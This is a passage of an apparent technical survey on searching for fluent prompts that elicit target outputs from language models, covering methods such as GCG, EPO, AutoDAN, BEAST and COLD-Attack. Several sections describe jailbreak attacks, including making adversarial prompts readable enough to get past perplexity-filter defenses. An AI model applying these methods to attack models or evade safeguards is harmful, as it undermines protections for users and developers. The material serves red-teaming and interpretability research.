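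ARCA updates one position at a time. It ranks the whole vocabulary using a fast approximation of the objective, then computes the exact objective for the top candidates and keeps the best. A forward pass gives part of the approximation exactly, and gradients are used to estimate the rest. GCG takes its gradient at the current token, but ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens. This is meant to give better estimates for replacements whose embeddings are far from the current token's.

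One test was to find prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, the search method that GCG builds on. Because the outputs were fixed, the exact term could not affect the ranking, so the gain must come from the averaging.

Many of the prompts ARCA found for fixed outputs were unnatural or gibberish. To make them more natural, Jones and colleagues added the average log probability of the prompt's tokens to the search objective, leaving out the first token because it has no context. They tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for this term, and sometimes fixed the opening words, for example to "She said". In the senator test they also tried allowing only lowercase tokens, because many nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalized words. The restriction lowered ARCA's success rate from 72% to 55% and AutoPrompt's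 from 58% to 30%.

Some of the short prompts were easy to read. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who no longer held the office, and "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. The language-switching prompts were harder to read. The prompt "faire affluent lieu versdu", which led to "is of the poor", consists mostly of French words but is not a French phrase. The score for French was a sum of per-token values, so word order did not affect it. Jones and colleagues used the same kind of score for toxicity because the search had fooled neural toxicity classifiers.

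ARCA also found more fluent prompts when the target model was better. In tests with short toxic outputs and no fluency term, its prompts for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, had a log perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower than its prompts for the smaller GPT-2, as measured by GPT-3. The researchers suggest that better language models could also make better fluency penalties.

### Sampling in embedding space

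FluentPrompt, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) presented in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, puts fluency directly into the gradient. It searches for a few tokens to place before a text so that GPT-2 classifies the text correctly. Unlike GCG, it moves the prompt's embeddings in small steps. Earlier attempts to do this lost most of their gains when they converted the final embeddings to real tokens, so FluentPrompt makes the conversion after every step:

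$$\tilde e^{\,i} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[\tilde e^{\,i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{E}(\tilde e^{\,i-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\; z\right]$$

Here $\tilde e$ holds the embeddings of the prompt, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a loss to minimize. The random noise $z$ shrinks as $\beta_i$ falls. $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each embedding with the nearest embedding of a real token. Adding decreasing noise to gradient steps, known as Langevin sampling, lets different runs produce different prompts.

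The loss combines the classification task with fluency:

$$\mathcal{E} = -\lambda_{\text{task}} \ln p(\text{label} \mid \tilde e, \text{text}) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \ln p(\tilde e), \qquad \lambda_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{fluency}} = 1$$

To compute $p(\tilde e)$, the method needs the probability of an embedding instead of a token. It multiplies the embedding at position $m$ by the model's output vector $h_{m-1}$ from the position before:

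$$p(\tilde e_m \mid \tilde e_{<m}) = \frac{\exp(h_{m-1} \cdot \tilde e_m)}{\sum_v \exp(h_{m-1} \cdot e_v)}$$

The sum runs over the embeddings $e_v$ of all tokens in the vocabulary. For a real token, this is the model's usual next-token probability. The embedding being scored, $\tilde e_m$, appears in the numerator, so the gradient of the log probability with respect to it is $h_{m-1}$. Each step therefore moves the embedding toward the model's prediction at that position. This gradient supplies the part that ARCA has to add separately.

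Shi and colleagues tested ten-token prompts on film reviews (SST-2), Amazon product reviews and news topics (AG News). Of the five fluency weights they tried, 0.003 worked best.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Log perplexity without | Log perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.75 | 9.86 |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.32 | 10.44 |
| AG News | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.04 | 10.13 |

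The fluency part of the loss can be about as large as the task part, even with a weight of only 0.003, because the weight multiplies a sum over the whole prompt. With nine scored tokens and a log perplexity of 10, the fluency part is about 0.27. The task part is 0.29 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 75%.

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, which suggests that prompts can be made more fluent without reducing accuracy. Most of the improvement was on Amazon, though, where the unpenalized search did no better than using no prompt (75.8%), so the penalty may have corrected a failing search there. The penalized runs also had an advantage because they used the best of several weights.

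On average, the prompts were still far from fluent. Their log perplexity of 9.86 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, roughly that of the least fluent "dog" prompt, though the models and prompt lengths differ. The best individual prompts were much more fluent. The five-token prompt `Kubrick, "The Shining` gave 87.5% accuracy on film reviews at a perplexity of 13, while a prompt found without the penalty reached 87.6% at a perplexity above a million. Another prompt, for news topics, had a perplexity of only 2.4, but it was a piece of a web address ending in "Superhero". Such addresses are evidently common enough in GPT-2's training data to be predictable.

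### A fixed penalty on GCG

GCG with a fixed penalty has usually given up elicitation strength for fluency. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, to see whether an attacker could get past a perplexity filter. They minimized

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to a penalty weight of $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Success fell quickly as $\alpha$ rose, and the search could not satisfy both terms. Jain and colleagues contrast this with image models, where they would expect an optimizer to satisfy a similar pair of objectives with little trouble, because pixels are continuous and there are many more of them to adjust.

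The same trade-off appears with harmless targets. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Describe the star formation process", and generated 100 responses to each with Vicuna-7B. For each instruction, they then searched for a different prompt that maximized the probability of those responses. They judged each prompt by estimating how much the model's distribution of responses to it differed from its distribution of responses to the original.

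GCG could find prompts with nearly the same effect as the original. For the star instruction, it found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 (lower is closer). When GPT-4 was asked to guess the instruction from the responses, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3.

When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty, the prompts had fewer strange tokens but usually matched the original less well. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer prompt without the penalty than with it for 70% of the instructions. The penalized prompts were still closer than GPT-4's guess for 81%. As an alternative to the penalty, the researchers removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary because they did not occur in a collection of English text. The resulting prompts had fewer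 special characters, and how well they matched the original did not change significantly.

Cardoso and colleagues considered whether the penalty, besides improving readability, might make the search less likely to get trapped among gibberish prompts with low activations. They ran GCG on 50 SAE latents, most of them difficult, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty seems to have made the search harder.

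In experiments by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the fluency of prompts found by GCG with a penalty depended heavily on the starting prompt. The method returned gibberish when it started from random tokens, but came much closer to the fluency of real questions when it started from a question written by a language model. GCG without the penalty produced far less fluent prompts from the same question, so the penalty helped keep a fluent prompt fluent, although it could not turn random tokens into a sentence. However, the penalized prompts made the wanted answer less probable than real questions did.

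### Several weights at once

A researcher who fixes $\lambda$ in advance has to guess how much a given amount of fluency will weaken the elicited behavior, and this differs from one target to the next. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$. Their algorithm, EPO, searches with several values of $\lambda$ at once and leaves the choice until the end.

EPO keeps a population of $M$ prompts, with one slot for each of the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$. In the "dog" experiment there were eight slots. The weights ran from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. A run works as follows:

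1. Fill the slots with prompts of a fixed length, either random or supplied by the user. The "dog" prompts started as 12 random tokens.
2. Compute the score and cross-entropy of every prompt, and take the gradient of the full objective, including the fluency penalty. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. Make several copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one from the shortlist. With 32 copies for each of eight prompts, this gives 256 candidates.
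4. Run the model on all the candidates. For each weight $\lambda_i$, put the candidate with the highest $L_{\lambda_i}$ into slot $i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with an occasional restart. The "dog" runs had 300 rounds.

With a single slot and a weight of zero, this is GCG.

Step 4 selects with replacement, so the same candidate can fill several slots. Selecting without replacement performed substantially worse. This is likely because one candidate is often the best for several neighboring weights, especially early on, so forcing the slots to differ would fill some of them with weaker prompts. Any candidate can enter any slot, so an edit to a fluent prompt may be the best choice for a slot that favors strength.

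To restart, EPO picks a random weight, keeps the prompt that is best under that weight and discards the rest. The "dog" runs restarted every 30 rounds. The population is much worse right after a restart, but within about ten rounds it is typically better than before at every level of fluency.

EPO applies the penalty at both stages, in the gradient and in the ranking. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that scoring fluency separately when choosing the shortlist, as Zhu and colleagues do, would probably be more reliable but would add another setting to tune. They used a long shortlist of 512 tokens for each position. In their rough experience, a shorter one made the search settle faster, but on much less fluent prompts. This fits the problem with shortlists described above, since a shorter shortlist is less likely to include a token that fits the sentence.

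### Choosing among the "dog" prompts

EPO returns an approximate Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt it found is both stronger and more fluent. Thompson and colleagues ran it twice for "dog" and published a frontier of seven prompts. The table gives each prompt's score and perplexity, and its $L_\lambda$ for three weights. The cross-entropy is the natural log of the perplexity. Bold marks the best value in each column.

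| Score for "dog" | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | $L$ with $\lambda = 10$ | $L$ with $\lambda = 1$ | $L$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | −44.4 | −5.86 | −2.01 |
| 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | **−44.1** | −3.54 | 0.52 |
| 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | −44.3 | −3.41 | 0.68 |
| 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | −50.1 | **−2.10** | 2.71 |
| 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | −54.7 | −2.24 | 3.01 |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | −83.6 | −4.24 | **3.69** |
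| 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | −93.8 | −5.22 | 3.64 |

With $\lambda = 10$, the best prompt is "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a score of $0.97 - 10 \times 4.51 \approx -44.1$. It reads almost like a sentence, but its advantage over the next most probable word is small. With $\lambda = 1$, the best prompt is "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which scores $3.24 - 5.34 = -2.10$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best prompt contains pieces of computer code. Its perplexity is 6,718, but the penalty is only 0.88, so it scores $4.57 - 0.88 = 3.69$.

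The choice changes from one prompt to the next when $\lambda$ equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their cross-entropies. Replacing "is" with "and" in the $\lambda = 1$ prompt gives the fifth prompt in the table. This raises the score by 0.35 and the cross-entropy by about 0.50, so it improves the penalized score only if $\lambda$ is below 0.71.

The last prompt is best only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.05, because its extra 0.05 of score comes with an extra point of cross-entropy. The first is best only if $\lambda$ is above about 10.9. Both values lie outside the range of weights that EPO used, so EPO would keep neither prompt if it chose among all seven.

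The seven prompts on the frontier fall into two groups of similar prompts. Three begin "animaux can range from those that can quickly", and the other four begin with "canine" and end with "The". The two groups may come from the two runs. Cardoso and colleagues criticize EPO for this lack of variety. They argue that because all candidates compete for all slots, the population soon consists of small variations on one prompt.

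### Why single-token edits get stuck

A search that changes one token at a time stops improving when it reaches a local optimum, a prompt for which every single-token replacement makes the objective worse, even if changing two tokens together would improve it. A fluency penalty creates more local optima because the tokens in a fluent text depend on one another.

Thompson and colleagues point to words that consist of two tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe", and "ostrich" into "ost" and "rich". A 12-token prompt contains "giraffe", and "ostrich" would elicit the target better. The only way to get from one to the other is through "ostaffe" or "girrich". If the probability of the word's second token drops from 0.9 to 0.00001 along the way, the cross-entropy rises by 0.95. With invented but plausible scores, the objective would then change like this:

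| Word in the prompt | Score | Cross-entropy | $L$ with $\lambda = 1$ | $L$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 2.0 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 1.60 |
| ostaffe | 2.2 | 4.95 | −2.75 | 1.71 |
| ostrich | 2.6 | 4.00 | −1.40 | 2.20 |

With $\lambda = 1$, choosing "ostaffe" lowers the objective, so the search is unlikely to reach "ostrich", even though "ostrich" would raise it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the small gain in score outweighs the penalty, so the search can pass through the nonsense word. In EPO, the first replacement could happen in the slot with the low weight, and after the second, the finished word could move into the slots with higher weights. Thompson and colleagues report that using several weights helps the search escape local optima, and this is one way it could do so. This route fails if "ostaffe" also lowers the score.

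The same thing happens between words. To turn "the dogs are" into "the dog is", a search has to pass through "the dogs is" or "the dog are". Changes near the start of a prompt are especially difficult, since they can make every later token less predictable. Zhu and colleagues cite this as a reason that optimizing a fixed-length sequence, as one would a fixed number of pixels, often fails to produce readable text.

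Search results vary by chance between runs and also depend on the kind of starting prompt. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 20% of the highest activation they had for that latent from real text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of their comparisons.

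*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a GCG-style search that edits ordinary text to make it harder to translate. The search avoids split words by allowing only words that the tokenizer encodes as a single token, so every replacement swaps one whole word for another. This restriction leaves a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, which excludes longer and rarer ones. It also does not help with "the dogs are", where two whole words have to change together. The search measures fluency with a classifier trained to recognize grammatical sentences, and uses perplexity only to select the final text.

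Thompson and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues both propose changing the edits themselves, by letting the search insert and delete tokens or change several at once. Nando Tezoh and colleagues do this in their sampler, which can replace two tokens in one move and can also insert or delete a token. The sampler also accepts some changes that make the prompt worse, which can help it leave a local optimum.

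### A penalty that arrives late

ADAPT, the method by Cardoso and colleagues, also varies the penalty weight, but over time instead of across slots. The weight in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s\,(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to $\lambda_{\max}$ and is steepest at round $t_{\text{mid}}$, with $s$ controlling how abrupt the rise is. Early in the search, the penalty is small, so candidates can pass through nonsense. Later, the penalty favors the more fluent of the prompts that already activate the latent.

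The penalty also applies only above a threshold. If $a(t)$ is the activation of the latent and $\tau$ the threshold, a candidate's score is

$$a(t) - \lambda_t \max\left(0,\; \mathrm{CE}(t) - \tau\right)$$

ADAPT's runs had 25 rounds and a maximum weight of 3. With illustrative values of $t_{\text{mid}} = 15$, $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 5$, the weight is 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. A prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 exceeds the threshold by 3, so its penalty is 0.06 in round 5 and 8.9 in round 25. A prompt with a cross-entropy of 4.5 is below the threshold, so it has no penalty.

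The threshold removes one reason that searches produce repetitive text. Under an ordinary penalty, a search can always improve its score by making the prompt more predictable, for example by repeating tokens. Once the prompt is below $\tau$, repetition helps only if it raises the activation.

Users can set the threshold to zero, which brings back a penalty on all prompts, or set $s$ to zero, which makes the weight constant at half of $\lambda_{\max}$.

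ADAPT applies the penalty when it evaluates candidates. It also gets fluent candidates by drawing replacements from the model's own predictions in about half of its main search rounds. At the end it returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of cross-entropy, so the penalty affects which prompts survive the search but not the final choice among them.

Cardoso and colleagues note that GCG's poor results with a constant penalty are not evidence against this schedule, which applies almost no penalty in the early rounds. Their comparison of ADAPT with GCG does not show that the schedule helps either, because ADAPT also starts from better prompts, generates candidates differently and keeps groups of prompts separate. Any of these differences could explain its higher activations.

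## Drawing candidates from a language model's predictions

A penalty acts on candidates that the search has already proposed. A search can instead take new tokens from a language model's predictions, so that it rarely proposes unlikely text. Most language models predict the next token, so the simplest searches of this kind build the prompt from left to right.

### One token at a time

AutoDAN, the method by Zhu and colleagues, adds one token at a time and never changes earlier ones. Because the new token is always the last, one forward pass gives the exact fluency of every candidate, and the search has to estimate only each candidate's effect on the target.

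Suppose the aim is again to make the model predict "dog" after the prompt. AutoDAN would choose each token as follows:

1. Put a random token at the end of the prompt. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the log probability of "dog" if it stood there instead.
2. Multiply these estimates by a weight and add them to the log probabilities that the model gives the same tokens as continuations of the prompt. Shortlist the tokens with the highest sums.
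3. Try each shortlisted token in the prompt and replace its estimate with the true log probability of "dog". The weight is different here, because gradients and log probabilities have different scales.
4. Draw one of the tokens at random, strongly favoring high sums, and repeat from step 1 with that token in place. When a token ranks first for the second time, add the latest draw to the prompt and move on to the next position.

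Zhu and colleagues found that a token usually takes about four rounds. In step 3, the sum for a token $v$ after the text $t$ is

$$S(v) = \ln p(v \mid t) + w \ln p(\text{dog} \mid t, v)$$

With $w = 1$, drawing tokens in proportion to $e^{S(v)}$ applies Bayes' rule, so each shortlisted token is drawn with its probability of coming next given that "dog" follows it. A larger $w$ exaggerates the preference for tokens that lead to "dog".

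The sum also adapts to how much choice the text leaves. Many words can follow "by", so the model spreads its probability widely, and its prediction has high entropy. After "by inject", nearly all the probability goes to "ing", and the entropy is low. The numbers below are invented, with $w = 1$:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability of the token | Its log | Log probability of "dog" afterward | Sum |
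|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | the | 0.2 | −1.6 | −7 | −8.6 |
| by | walking | 0.01 | −4.6 | −3 | **−7.6** |
| by inject | ing | 0.97 | −0.03 | −7 | **−7.0** |
| by inject | walking | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −3 | −16.8 |

In both places, "walking" improves the target by 4. After "by", it lowers fluency by only 3, so the search selects it. After "by inject", it lowers fluency by 13.8, so the search selects "ing" instead and completes the word "injecting". Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern in a real search, where adding the target replaced four of the model's top five tokens at a position with many readable options and one at a position with few.

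This protection depends on the weight. With $w = 4$, the gain from "walking" would count as 16, enough to break the word. When Zhu and colleagues roughly doubled the weight in a search against a chat version of Llama-2, the average perplexity of the prompts rose from 197 to 769, though runs varied widely.

Two methods from 2023 are called AutoDAN. From here on, the name refers to the one by Zhu and colleagues. The one by Liu and colleagues is a genetic algorithm that recombines and alters handwritten prompts. It uses no gradients, and its output is fluent largely because the handwritten prompts are. Zhu and colleagues argue that relying on these prompts also limits the variety of its output. In *COLD-Attack*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of the prompts that both methods found for Vicuna, using a score based on the share of distinct word sequences. Liu's method scored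 0.12 and Zhu's scored 0.48.

### Beam search without gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a method that uses beam search without using gradients. At each step, BEAST holds $k_1$ prompts and draws $k_2$ different next tokens for each from the model's predictions, which gives $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates. It then scores the candidates on the target and keeps the best $k_1$. At the end, it returns the best-scoring prompt it has found at any length.

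For the "dog" target, suppose the beam holds "Every morning he" and "My neighbor has a", and BEAST draws three tokens for each. The draws might be "walked", "read" and "drank" for the first prompt, and "big", "new" and "garden" for the second. BEAST then measures how probable "dog" is after each of the six candidates and keeps two, probably "My neighbor has a big" and "My neighbor has a new".

The search drops "Every morning he walked" because "dog" seldom comes directly after "walked", even though adding "the" would have made it a strong prompt. BEAST and AutoDAN score each token as if the prompt ended there, so they can miss a word that helps only in combination with a later one. A wider beam keeps more of the lower-scoring prompts but needs more forward passes. AutoDAN has no beam and keeps only one prompt at each step.

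BEAST accounts for fluency only when it draws tokens, and then selects which candidates to keep by their score on the target alone. This matters when one next token is far more likely than the rest. If BEAST has to draw 20 different tokens after "by inject", one will almost certainly be "ing", but the other 19 must come from the remaining 3% of the probability. If one of those 19 raises the target score most, BEAST keeps it and breaks the word. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore use $k_2$ to control readability, with smaller values giving more readable text.

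### Sampling a whole sequence

Left-to-right methods are a poor fit when the new text has to lead into something already written. For example, one story in the test by Graham and colleagues opens with Max trying a new hiking trail in the mountains and ends as he reaches the summit. The rewritten sentence in between has to fit the text on both sides and make "injured" more likely than "triumphant" as the last word.

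COLD-Attack works on all positions at once. It adapts a method for ordinary text generation from *COLD Decoding* (2022) and, like FluentPrompt, uses Langevin sampling. It adjusts a table $\tilde y$ that holds a score for every vocabulary token at every position, and converts the table to text only at the end, rather than converting embeddings to real tokens after every step.

The requirements go into an energy function, which is low when the text meets them. For the hiking story it could be

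$$E(\tilde y) = -\lambda_1 \ln p(\text{injured} \mid \text{story with } \tilde y) \;-\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i}\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<i}) \ln \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde y_i)_v$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights and $y_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. The second term is lowest when the scores at each position, converted to probabilities by the softmax function, match the language model's own prediction there. Further terms can ask for certain keywords or for a meaning close to that of a given sentence. Each step moves the table toward lower energy and adds noise. In *COLD Decoding*, the noise shrinks over time, so the process starts by exploring and ends by optimizing.

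Guo and colleagues decode text from the finished table from left to right. At each position, they take the language model's $k$ most probable next tokens and choose the one with the highest score in the table. They report that choosing the highest-scoring token from the whole vocabulary typically produces text that isn't fluent, even though the energy function includes a fluency term. For example, after "He checked the weather and packed the", "bandage" might have the highest score in the table. If the model's $k$ most probable tokens include "car", "tent" and "wrong" but not "bandage", the method might choose "wrong".

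Restricting the proposals made the text readable, which a fluency term alone had not done. But the restriction depends only on the text before each position, and the decoding never checks that the last word leads into the next sentence. That may be one reason COLD-Attack's text was less fluent when it had to fit between two fixed passages. Average perplexity in that setting ranged from 45 to 99 across models and tasks, compared with 25 to 33 when the text only had to continue a passage.

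### Edits anywhere in the prompt

FLRT, the method by Thompson and Sklar, takes its tokens from a language model as BEAST does, but can use them anywhere in the prompt. Each candidate differs from the current prompt by one random edit. Starting from "My neighbor walks her", the four kinds of edit could give:

- insertion: "My neighbor always walks her"
- deletion: "neighbor walks her"
- swap: "My sister walks her"
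- addition at the end: "My neighbor walks her old"

For every edit except a deletion, the method draws several tokens from the model's predictions at that position and picks one at random. It then measures the full objective, including the fluency penalty, for all the candidates. It also stores the best prompts found so far, so it still has them after a round of bad candidates.

Insertions and deletions let a search make some edits in one step that a fixed-length search can only make in many. GCG and EPO replace tokens without changing the length, so to add "always" to a sentence, they would have to shift every later word one place to the right, one replacement at a time. The sentence would make no sense until they finished.

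A left-to-right model's predictions for the middle of a prompt ignore the words that come after. For example, "down" is a likely continuation of "The cat sat", but replacing "on" with "down" in "The cat sat on the mat" gives "The cat sat down the mat". FLRT therefore still needs its fluency penalty to reject such edits. Drawing tokens from the model also doesn't prevent repetition, because both the model's predictions and the fluency penalty favor repeated words.

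Another limit of these searches is that each edit changes a single token. Graham and colleagues address this with two extensions of EPO that occasionally rewrite many tokens at once.

In EPO-Assist, the search runs as usual for 50 iterations, then GPT-4o writes new prompts based on the current ones. EPO adds these to the search and continues editing them. GPT-4o receives neither the target word nor a description of the feature and has to infer what the prompts have in common, so EPO's gradients still guide the search. In the hiking story, GPT-4o could turn scattered words about bad weather and missing equipment into a normal sentence, which EPO would then adjust. Standard EPO can occasionally produce such a sentence without GPT-4o, and for this story it found "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

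EPO-Inpainting keeps the strongest tokens in place and rewrites the text around them with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA is trained to fill in randomly removed tokens, and it generates text by filling in blanks over several steps. Unlike a left-to-right model, it uses the words on both sides of a gap.

Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting freezes the 25% of tokens that activate the target most. It also freezes each of the remaining tokens with a probability of 25%, to give the new text some grammatical structure to build on. LLaDA then rewrites everything else, about 56% of the prompt on average. Here is an invented example for an SAE latent that responds to dogs:

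| Stage | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | `( puppy blue its leash seven >< of the kennel door 1.` |
| Frozen tokens | `_ puppy _ its leash _ _ _ the kennel _ _` |
| After | `Her puppy slipped its leash and ran past the kennel this morning` |

The words "puppy", "leash" and "kennel" activate the latent, while "its" and "the" remain unchanged by chance. The rewrite changes seven words together, whereas a search that changes one token at a time would probably get stuck partway.

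EPO-Inpainting requires a measure of how much each token contributes. An SAE latent has an activation at every token, but the story task measures only the prediction at the end, so Graham and colleagues did not use EPO-Inpainting there. Both versions activated most of the tested SAE latents more strongly than standard EPO did. Neither guarantees fluent text, because EPO resumes its single-token edits after each rewrite and can make the text less fluent again.

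### Filling in a prompt to match its response

A diffusion language model can also write the entire prompt. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a chat model gives the probability of a response $y$ after a prompt $x$, while a prompt search needs the reverse:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(y)}$$

A left-to-right model cannot directly sample prompts from this distribution, because it generates the prompt before the response. A diffusion model can generate either part given the other.

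Suppose the target response is "Most dogs need at least one walk a day." The procedure starts with both the prompt and the response blank. At each step, the model fills in all the blanks, and the procedure overwrites the response with the target sentence. It then keeps some of the new prompt tokens and blanks out the rest to be filled in again. After the last step, the prompt might read "How often should I walk my dog?"

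This replaces a search with repeated sampling. If a single sample works on the target model with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N$$

The chance that at least one of sixty samples succeeds is 95% when $\alpha$ is 1 in 20, but 6% when it is 1 in 1,000. Lüdke and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ is often large enough because the diffusion model and the target were trained on much of the same internet text, so their predictions about which prompts lead to which responses are largely similar. For the same reason, one set of samples can be used against several target models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the method a "nearly free" baseline for later work, since it needs no extra training, no optimization for each prompt and no access to the target's internals.

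The method draws prompts in proportion to how often they would accompany the response in ordinary text. So if one model has a quirk, such as a habit that only its developers trained into it, a second model's predictions won't favor the prompts that trigger it. The method also needs a written response to hold fixed, so it does not apply directly to an SAE latent.

Filling in prompts can fail for a simpler reason. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) had the public version of LLaDA fill in 128 tokens ahead of a mathematics question, with solved examples as context. LLaDA filled most of the space with end-of-text markers. Another diffusion model, Dream, did the same task, and its accuracy on the questions fell from 79% to 54%. They trace the failure to the last stage of training, which blanks out tokens in responses but never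 in prompts.

They trained LLaDA further with blanks in both the instructions and the responses, then had it complete the instructions for grading other models' answers. On 2,780 grading tasks, the rank correlation between its grades and the reference grades was 0.55, compared with 0.41 after the same training with blanks only in the responses and 0.08 for the public model. The completed instructions were not always what a person would write. In one scoring guide, the model replaced the description "Poor overall" with "Score of 1.2". This helped because it encouraged grades with decimals, which matched human ratings better.

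EPO-Inpainting uses the same public LLaDA model that failed in this test, but its gaps have frozen words around them, which may make them easier to fill than a long empty block. In their argument, Lüdke and colleagues explicitly leave aside the effects of instruction tuning, the training stage that Fujinuma and Sakaguchi blame.

### How restricted proposals compare with a penalty

With a fluency penalty of any finite weight, the search will still accept a meaningless token if it raises the target score enough. A high target score cannot override a limit such as COLD-Attack's, which admits only the $k$ most probable tokens, but this limit restricts a token's rank, not its probability. After "by inject", for example, even the tenth most probable token is likely to be nonsense. Sampling, as in BEAST, is a looser constraint because it can select any token.

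Restricted proposals can also exclude good prompts. Suppose a latent responds only to "sassafras", and the model gives that word a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "We planted a". The sentence is natural, but a search limited to the 50 most probable tokens will never try it, and a search that samples 20 tokens has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so. Under a penalty, the word adds about 1 to the cross-entropy of a 12-token prompt, which a strong activation easily outweighs. The gradient would probably put the word on the shortlist.

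Searches that use the penalty can have trouble reaching readable text, as those that started from random tokens showed. Guo and colleagues compared several methods on the same attack requests and measured the perplexity of all the prompts with Vicuna-7B. Running times are for one prompt on one V100 GPU.

| Search | Minutes per prompt, Vicuna-7B | Perplexity, prompts for Vicuna-7B | Perplexity, prompts for Llama-2-7B |
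|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 157 | 822 | 5,740 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 158 | 78 | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN | 355 | 33 | 152 |
| COLD-Attack | 16 | 33 | 25 |

The penalty made GCG's prompts much more fluent and added almost no time, but the methods that restrict proposals produced even more fluent prompts, especially on Llama-2. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced COLD-Attack. Its experiments also stopped both GCG searches as soon as an attack seemed to work, which gave the penalty less time to take effect.

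The differences in time come mostly from how many candidates each step tests. A GCG step tests several hundred. An AutoDAN round tests about as many for a single position, and takes longer as the prompt grows. Zhu and colleagues found that a round took less time than a GCG step on 20 tokens while AutoDAN's prompt was shorter than 20 tokens, and about twice as long when it reached 100 to 150. They reported about the same total time for both methods, but they counted AutoDAN's time only until its results peaked, usually within 50 tokens. This may explain why Guo and colleagues found that AutoDAN took more than twice as long as GCG.

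COLD-Attack is faster because it takes a gradient at each step without testing candidates. BEAST needs no gradients and only one step per token, though it does test candidates. Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST runs 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting use rewrites so rarely that they add almost no running time, most of which goes to EPO's backward passes.

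## Training a model to write the prompts

The methods described so far run a new search for each target. A third way to get fluent prompts is to train a language model to write them from a description of the wanted output. The model is pretrained, so its text is already fluent, and this training only has to make its prompts effective. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that the training takes a lot of compute, but that this compute is spread over many targets.

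### Fluency as a prior

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat the task as a problem in probability. Suppose someone has seen a model's response $y$ and wants to guess the prompt $t$ that led to it. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(t \mid y) = \frac{p(t)\,p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor, $p(t)$, is the prior, the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt regardless of the response. The second is the probability of the response given that prompt. Their product divided by $p(y)$ is the posterior. A gibberish prompt may make the response almost certain and still have a low posterior, because its prior is tiny.

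The logarithm of the posterior has the same form as the penalized objective of the token searches. The log probability of an $n$-token prompt is $-n$ times its cross-entropy, so

$$\ln p(t \mid y) = \ln p(y \mid t) - n\,\mathrm{CE}(t) - \ln p(y)$$

The last term is the same for every prompt, so if the elicitation strength is the log probability of the response, the most probable prompt maximizes the penalized objective with $\lambda = n$. This Bayesian weight is 12 for a 12-token prompt and 64 for a 64-token prompt.

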